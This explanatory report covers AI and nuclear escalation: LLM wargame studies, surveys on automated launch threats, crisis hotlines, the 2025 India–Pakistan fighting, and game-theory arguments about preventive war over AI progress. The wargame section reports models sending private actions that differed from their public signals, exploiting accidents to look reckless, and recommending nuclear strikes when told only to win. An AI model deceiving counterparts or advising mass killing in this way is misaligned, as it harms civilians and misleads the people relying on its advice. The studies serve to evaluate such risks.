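Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but an adviser could still ask a language model to draft options or predict what a rival will do. To test how models behave in a crisis, researchers have had them play leaders in wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which five models managed a 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of the game.

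In the best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers or a ranking.

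In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic attack on the other side's homeland. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one changed it to all-out war. Payne added this rule to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. Only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them, for example by letting an opponent think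 they were reckless.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all its games against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances, but with one it won 75 per cent and used the weapons every time. The samples are small, as the rates of nuclear use work out at one appearance in six and eight in eight. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario. Still, a government that tested a model only in exercises without time pressure could get a misleading idea of how it would behave in a crisis.

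*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models as advisers to real countries in 151 situations, 76 of which concerned escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

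The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asks a model once therefore can't tell whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real doctrine, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

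*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The instructions told them to win and never mentioned civilians, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In a second test with English instructions, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it had to reason in English and 37 per cent when it had to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often raised moral costs that the instructions had left out. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

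GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a real country, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game between two nuclear-armed states | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with deadline | The same game with a time limit | 100% of appearances |
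| Touchent | One move against an opponent that can't retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs |

The same model looks cautious, erratic or ruthless depending on the experiment's rules. The rate of nuclear use in any one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend it elsewhere. The models' advice changes easily with a deadline, a different language or a second attempt, and that finding does carry over. Most of these models already have successors, which might behave differently.

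### What a simulation can show about real leaders

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games played only by language models provide data about language models, not about people. It also suggests that models escalate because they learn from public sources. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts. This explanation is plausible but untested. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a separate game between two AI-led nuclear powers and concludes that nobody yet knows what causes models to escalate.

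Few studies compare models directly with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave models and 107 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether they had to simulate a discussion before choosing. They also did not reproduce the effects of the experts' backgrounds and personal preferences. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether models are more or less warlike than people.

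A wargame can change how its human players think, even though they aren't facing real destruction either. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A game between two copies of a model has no human players whose thinking could change in this way.

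AI may be more useful as an opponent for human players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries played an Arctic crisis against a Russian side run by an off-the-shelf AI system. The game was meant to test whether AI could imitate a state convincingly. Panda and Reddie recommend similar supporting roles for AI, such as writing scenarios, suggesting what an adversary might do and analysing notes after a game.

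*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington. Peters accepts that humans must make the decisions but wants planners to use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to each option. In one invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base, and the model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in return, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary better than people can, refusing to use it would be irresponsible.

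That argument is sound if the condition holds, but there is little evidence that it does. Planners would need dozens of similar crises to learn whether a forecast of 2 per cent should have been 10, and there have been almost none. In Payne's games, models were fairly good at predicting each other until a deadline approached. Gemini twice mentioned GPT-5.2's reputation for backing down just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. It would be safer to ask a model for reactions that planners have overlooked, without percentages. An unlikely suggestion can be valuable even if the model can't judge how unlikely it is, provided people have time to think about it.

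### Threats that remove the human

A leader might also give up decision time on purpose. In a standoff, each side wants the other to believe it won't back down. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this to two drivers racing towards each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an automated nuclear launch system could have the same effect.

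Their survey described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Every respondent first read a vague warning from President Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and then an explicit threat of nuclear attack. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The respondents were two samples of the British public, with 800 and about 1,060 people, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). The MPs read both versions of the threat in random order.

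| Average answer from MPs | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to ignoring it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia. Support for defying it was about 9 percentage points lower than when Putin kept the decision, equivalent to about ten of the 117 MPs. But they did not think a nuclear attack or an accident was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

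The public reacted more strongly. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accident by 13. The second survey, which used milder wording, also found that automated threats were more credible, but not that they made people significantly more willing to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, summarises the work as showing that automated threats were more credible and more effective. This oversimplifies the 2025 results, in which no other group showed both effects as clearly as the first public sample.

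The survey also tested automation under the conditions most favorable to it, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the system was on. A real leader would struggle to prove that a launch system was active and that nobody could override it. Even so, a modest advantage might tempt a reckless government. The danger would be far greater than the survey can measure, because there would be nobody in Petrov's position to doubt a false signal.

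### Hotlines, and calls that nobody answers

Once a leader has decided what to do, the rival needs to understand that decision correctly. The Washington–Moscow hotline has carried text rather than voice calls since 1963, partly because leaders can choose written words more carefully and translators can check them. Each side writes in its own language, and the receiving side translates. Military staff at the Pentagon operate the American end around the clock.

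The original link used long random keys on paper tape, which each country delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. Only someone with the matching key could send a message that the other side could read. A readable message was therefore good evidence that it came from the right terminal, but not that the leader had approved every word. Operators also exchanged regular test messages to catch faults before a crisis.

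During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline. When American aircraft took off to help a US ship that Israel had attacked by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres do similar work at a lower level, with duty officers sending standard notifications. In November 2024, Russia used this channel to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new nuclear-capable missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning gave American officers a reason not to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

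Other governments have ignored calls or failed to make them. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine daily calls that April. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged it only two days later, although the two militaries had a hotline. The equipment probably worked in each case, but governments sometimes stay silent to show anger or because they need time to find out what their own forces have done.

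CATALINK is a proposed hotline that would connect all nuclear-armed states and keep working when ordinary networks fail. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) presents it as a way for leaders to exchange secure and verifiable messages in a nuclear crisis. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, leaders and officials would each have a simple device called a Puck that sends text messages within minutes. A second component, the Broker, would route each message through a dedicated network called ROCCS. The design would be open source, so every government could inspect the code instead of trusting a rival's equipment.

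No government uses CATALINK yet. The Swiss and German foreign ministries are supporting the project through 2027, and the Institute for Security and Technology set up a working group on crisis communications in December 2025. The institute's *CATALINK Brief* (2026) lists technical development and building diplomatic support among the next steps, and says the system needs most nuclear-armed states to join, ideally all of them. Most existing hotlines connect only two countries, and a cyberattack or nuclear explosion could cut them off. CATALINK could solve these problems, but it can't make a leader answer. Using it regularly for minor matters might make a reply more likely, because officials who already exchange routine messages have less to explain when they respond during a crisis.

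AI translation could save a few minutes on any of these channels and let a leader read a draft while human translators check it. The human check would still matter because a phrase such as "all necessary measures" can be a routine formula or a threat, and a fluent translation may hide the ambiguity. Each government could also send its own translation with the original, so that a difference between the two versions would show where a misunderstanding might start.

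### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the clearest example of a crisis between nuclear-armed states since generative AI came into wide use. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it described as terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Four days of air, missile and drone attacks followed.

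False reports spread quickly in both India and Pakistan. A deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. Indian television channels announced an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened. The Pakistani government's social media account posted a clip from a video game as footage of the fighting. Only the deepfake needed AI. There is no public evidence that any of these reports changed a military decision, although they may have made compromise harder by raising public expectations of victory.

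The most dangerous moment was probably early on 10 May, when India attacked several Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said later that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. As a politician, he had reason to exaggerate, but the short flight times between the two countries make his claim believable. With so little time, the sensible policy is to wait for the missile to explode before deciding how to respond. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

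Pakistan's own signals were hard to read. The military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no such meeting had taken place and none was planned. The announcement may have been a deliberate warning, or officials may have contradicted each other. An AI system that scanned the news for signs of nuclear preparation could have found both statements within seconds and still been unable to tell which explanation was right.

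The Indian and Pakistani armies had a direct line between their directors of military operations. India's director said that India tried to talk just after the first strikes, but that Pakistan refused and replied that a severe response was inevitable. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director called, and the two agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time, less than two hours after the call. American officials had been phoning both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did. India maintains that the two sides settled it directly. Whatever the American contribution, the line was useful only once both governments wanted to talk.

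Rumours about nuclear sites lasted longer than the fighting. India had also struck an air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Social media users claimed that an Indian missile had hit the storage site and caused a radiation leak. An Indian air marshal denied on 12 May that India had attacked the hills. The IAEA said it knew of no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. Its statement came several days after the strikes, too late to help a leader who needed to know on the morning of 10 May.

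## Whether expected AI breakthroughs could provoke a preventive attack

A nuclear crisis could also begin if a government believed that a rival was about to pull far ahead in AI. If AI took over most AI research, progress could speed up and turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country. The government that was behind might expect to be inferior for good and attack while it still could. It might think it had only months to act, while redesigning its nuclear forces or negotiating a treaty would take years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that sudden AI advances could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely.

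An attack provoked by expected AI breakthroughs would be preventive, meaning it aims at a future threat, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to one that seems imminent.

### Why promises may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach one. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Even if they understand each other perfectly, they may face a commitment problem, meaning that they can't rely on a deal because no higher authority can enforce it.

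Fearon's model has infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing something worth 1 in each period. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later, the winner takes everything from then on, and a war costs the declining state c. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

2(1 − p₁) − c

If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period the rising state will offer only what its rival could get by fighting, which is 1 − p₂ − c, or nothing if that is negative. The declining state therefore attacks when

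2(1 − p₁) − c > 1 + max(0, 1 − p₂ − c)

With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, attacking is worth 1.3 to the rising state's rival and waiting is worth 1, so the rival attacks. The rising state would promise to be generous later, but the rival knows that the rising state will have no reason to keep that promise.

The speed of the change matters. If p₂ were only 0.5, waiting would be worth 1.4 and the peace would hold; the tipping point is p₂ = 0.6. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, all caused by large, rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small change as it comes.

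Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans even without a war. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war. Fearon also suggests that the rising state could avoid such a conflict by limiting its new strength or sharing it. The short lag between the best closed and open-weight AI models has a similar effect, because it limits how far ahead anyone can get.

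Now let c be 10 to represent nuclear retaliation. Attacking is worth −8.6 and waiting is still worth 1, so the declining state does not attack. If retaliation is uncertain, with c equal to 0.1 without it and 10 with it, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 3 per cent. It would have to believe either that it could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons first, or that its attack was too limited or too well hidden to bring a nuclear response.

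Nuclear weapons also affect p₂. A rising state can't expect to win a later war outright if the declining state could still destroy its cities. The danger therefore depends on leaders believing that they can escape retaliation or that their rival soon will.

### How hard it would be to escape retaliation

Keeping the chance that any target survives to three per cent is demanding. If the outcome for each target were independent of the others, an attacker would need about a 99.4 per cent chance of destroying each of five submarines at sea, or about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers.

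*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the deterrent effect in a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from it exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of launching it. With D = 100 and I = 1, the gain must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 102 if it has a 50 per cent chance.

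In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection from the research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to give anyone that kind of confidence. Fearon's reasons are that thousands of steps would have to go right at once, nobody could rehearse them against a real opponent, and an AI system's estimate of the odds would rest on assumptions nobody could check. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist's stronger claim that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer. The obstacles differ from one means of attack to another.

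Detecting submarines at long range relies mainly on sound, because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. AI can pick out faint patterns in noisy recordings, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. A day after being detected, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England. Countries can also make their submarines quieter, use decoys or keep them close to home, as the Soviet Union did once its missiles could reach the United States from defended waters. According to Fearon, missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if they could no longer hide in the oceans. American submarines secretly followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, but that advantage didn't lead to a first strike.

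Mobile missiles are probably more exposed to AI, because satellites can photograph trucks and software can search the pictures. But a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile fired from another continent arrives. Crews can also hide in tunnels, put out decoys, move between satellite passes or jam the satellites. Weapons that change course in flight or are launched from nearby would leave crews less time. A country with few launchers and few roads is at greater risk than Russia or China.

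**Missile defence.** A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and an interceptor has to be close by to hit the missile in that time. The warheads then coast through space alongside light decoys that follow the same path. AI may get better at telling warheads from decoys, but a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. Attackers can also avoid the defence. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone was partly a response to American missile defence, and Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

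AI is advancing fastest in cyberattack, and a successful attack on command systems could stop launch orders from getting through. The operators would eventually restore the links, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that happens. Fearon recommends isolating command networks more strictly and using printed tables of random codes. Some forces can retaliate even if they lose contact with their government. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case.

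The table compares how long each threat takes to build with how long its target needs to adapt. Entries without dates are rough estimates.

| Threat | Time to build it | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Most of a decade for the first American seabed listening network, in the 1950s | Weeks: send more submarines to sea or keep them in home waters | 11 years for the first Columbia-class submarine (2020 to 2031) |
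| Finding mobile missiles | Months for better software, years for more satellites | Hours or days: disperse, hide and use decoys | Years for new tunnels and launchers |
| Missile defence | 13 years for the first 44 American long-range interceptors (2004 to 2017) | Months to a few years: add warheads to existing missiles | About 16 years from America's exit from the missile defence treaty to Russia's unveiling of Poseidon (2002 to 2018) |
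| Cyberattack on command | Days to months | Hours or days: disconnect equipment and use other channels | Until 2030 or 2031 for new encryption |

New submarines and encryption take so long to develop and deploy that a determined attacker could find a weakness first. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes this argument using the example of the Columbia-class submarine, and adds that it isn't clear whether any changes to present systems would protect them from weaknesses that AI finds. The argument is strongest for cyberattack, where the attacker may need only software. In the other three cases, the attacker also has to build and test hardware, while the target can usually respond with cheap measures that need no new technology.

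Those cheap measures can themselves be dangerous. Sending submarines to sea and dispersing launchers can look like preparation for war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how a government that fears losing its command system can also automate retaliation, despite the risk from false alarms. Fearon accepts that even successful efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could be risky and expensive.

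### What leaders might believe anyway

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the actual state of the technology. A government could attack because it wrongly expects a rival to gain an unbeatable weapon, or it could fail to notice a real danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely.

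Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some reassurance, because none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, already have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either would be far riskier than any of these.

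Leaders have accepted very high risks when they thought enough was at stake. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues use that crisis to argue that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

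Much depends on what the declining state thinks it would lose. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the possibility that a country with overwhelming AI would use it to destroy another state's independence. Suppose the declining state in the earlier example counts this as a further loss of 5, half as bad as nuclear retaliation. It would certainly suffer this loss if it fought and was defeated, and would suffer it with probability s if it waited. With q as the chance of retaliation, it attacks when

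9.9q < 0.3 + 5(s − 0.3)

| Chance of being dominated after waiting (s) | Highest chance of nuclear retaliation it would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 10% | None: it never attacks |

How quickly the right-hand column falls matters more than the invented numbers. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary of the United States would have reason to doubt three things: that the advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will want to use it this way. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance of being true, s would be about 22 per cent and the declining state would not attack. A modest increase in trust could therefore prevent a war, even without a guarantee.

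Building that trust is difficult. A public promise is credible if the country making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but the gains from dominating the world could be enormous. A country that had already won would also care less about its reputation. And its intentions could change with its leaders, or because it had become so powerful. Patell and Guest suggest several measures, including instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. An adversary would still need a way to check that the model in military use was the one it had seen.

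### The case for and against racing

Some American politicians and technology executives draw the opposite conclusion, that the United States should be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this reasoning with two countries that score 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

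Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overstate the value of racing, because racing makes a preventive war more likely, leaves less time to make AI safe, and may not bring even the winner world domination. If these risks cut the value of racing alone from 4 to, say, 2.5, a country does best to hold back when its rival does. It should still race if its rival is certain to, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They add that the United States might lose the race, or that both countries might lose control of what they build.

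*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. In its model, a disaster caused by runaway AI harms both countries no matter which one built the AI, so a country that waits gains no protection. The size of the possible disaster therefore has no effect on the decision to race, whereas in the nuclear case greater damage makes a first strike less attractive. This result holds only if waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely. If one country's restraint makes the other more cautious, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, the size of the disaster does affect the decision.

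Fearon's essay also weakens the case for racing. If AI can't free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, a nuclear-armed state that comes second would not be at its rival's mercy. North Korea has a tiny economy and still deters an American invasion. Fearon is more worried about AI helping small groups make biological weapons, a danger that gives Washington and Beijing a common interest. But the argument about retaliation applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, and it is less reassuring about economic pressure or political interference, which can do serious harm without giving a country a reason to use nuclear weapons.

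### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to turn the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with milder measures such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organisation, rivals have a motive to intervene because a state that kept control of a superintelligence could threaten them, and one that lost control would endanger everyone.

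Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that knowing who carried out the sabotage therefore matters less. They think sabotage would be feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is poor, and a few suppliers make the essential chips. Their main red line is AI research that runs entirely without people.

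Critics have attacked almost every part of this plan:

- Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection.
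- Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, doubts that sabotage would be as reliable a threat as nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence.
- David Abecassis argues that AI could go from the red line to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

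The vagueness of the red line may be a bigger weakness than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. They argue that deterrence can work with vague limits, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. But a blackout is obvious, whereas AI companies are handing their research over to AI gradually. METR found that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic while people still directed that work. A rival might wait too long if it held out for full automation, or attack an ordinary company if it acted earlier.

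Sabotage also wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because it only delays the shift in power. Engineers can rebuild a data centre and restore the model from a copy that fits on a hard drive. The saboteur would face the same decision again a year or two later, against a rival with better defences and a grievance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They hope deterrence would last long enough for governments to agree on inspections.

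In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the US AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that attacking it would achieve little. MAIM, by contrast, requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, and its supporters warn that heavy protection could look like a bid for dominance. Resilience probably makes an attack less tempting once it is in place, but while the United States is building it, a rival might think it is losing its last chance to attack effectively. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, which could make that period less dangerous.

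### Whether faster progress could be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do and tend to assume the worst. The early nuclear age was like this, with repeated crises from 1945 to 1962. Fast, visible AI progress would shorten the period of uncertainty. Advanced AI could also help governments predict how a rival would read a blockade or a troop movement, which might prevent misunderstandings.

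Kreps's argument addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Better information helps when states would make peace if they understood each other. In the two-period example, the states already understand each other, and the declining state attacks because it correctly predicts its own decline. Faster AI progress makes that decline steeper. Transparency could even prompt an attack by removing the doubts that Patell and Guest consider valuable.

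Kreps's case also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of data centres. Companies are becoming less open, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps is probably right that secrecy is harmful, but most of the benefit she describes comes from openness, which doesn't require a faster race.

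### A crisis over an AI project

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company has handed its research over to AI and that its models are improving every week. The Chinese government demands that the work stop. Existing hotlines could carry the demand and the reply within minutes, but it is much less clear what the reply could prove.

In 1962 American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. When the missiles left, Soviet crews uncovered them on the decks of their ships so that the Americans could count them. An AI project can't be checked this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that satellites can help estimate a data centre's capacity but can't show which algorithms it is running. A company could switch off a data centre to prove that it had stopped, but this would also cut off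 its customers, and the company could continue elsewhere with a copy of the model.

AI progress is hard to measure even with a developer's cooperation. METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff for more than two months, and its estimate of the speed-up still had a wide margin of error. A hostile government with a few stolen documents would know far less, and might have to decide within days whether to attack.

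The American president might also struggle to keep a promise to stop, because private companies do the work and Washington may not know exactly what they are doing. The government has delayed the release of new models before, but supervising research inside a company is harder. Beijing might not believe that a company was independent. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power.

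Existing institutions could still help. A government could use a hotline to deny responsibility for a fire or cyberattack at a rival's data centre, or to ask for time before the rival retaliates. Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres could add notices about large AI projects to those they already send. Neither measure would establish whether research had stopped. If AI could reach superintelligence within weeks, as Abecassis fears, there would be no time to find out. If it took a year or more, outside experts could conduct a review like METR's during the crisis, provided both governments had already agreed whom to trust with it.

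## Negotiating rules, and how long agreement takes

Governments can call on outside experts during a crisis only if they have already agreed to do so. Nuclear agreements have taken anywhere from a few days to several decades. To make a rule, governments have to recognise a problem, agree on terms, sign them and bring them into force. Someone then has to enforce the rule, and governments have to revise it as technology changes, which can be harder than writing it.

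### How long earlier agreements took

| Agreement | First sign of the problem | Signed | Took effect | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | April 1986, Chernobyl | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | October 1962, Cuban crisis | June 1963 | August 1963 | 10 months |
| Partial test ban | March 1954, fallout from an American test | August 1963 | October 1963 | Over 9 years |
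| NPT | October 1958, Irish proposal at the UN | July 1968 | March 1970 | Over 11 years |
| Limit on total strategic warheads (START I) | August 1968, first American test of multiple warheads | July 1991 | December 1994 | Over 26 years |
| Comprehensive test ban | April 1954, Indian proposal | September 1996 | Not yet | Over 72 years so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts from the arrival of nuclear weapons in the 1940s and so concludes that the NPT took about 25 years.

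The two fastest agreements, the hotline and the accident convention, each followed a frightening event. Both dealt only with communication and required no country to give up weapons. The hotline did not need a vote in the US Senate. The accident convention obliges a country to report any accident that could send radiation across its borders, as the Soviet Union had been slow to do after Chernobyl.

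American, British and Soviet negotiators argued for years about how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. The superpowers kept testing underground for almost three decades.

The comprehensive test ban shows how one step, ratification, can hold up a whole treaty. Formal negotiations took less than three years, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several, including the United States, never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test in the two decades after 1998, so the treaty has probably had some effect anyway.

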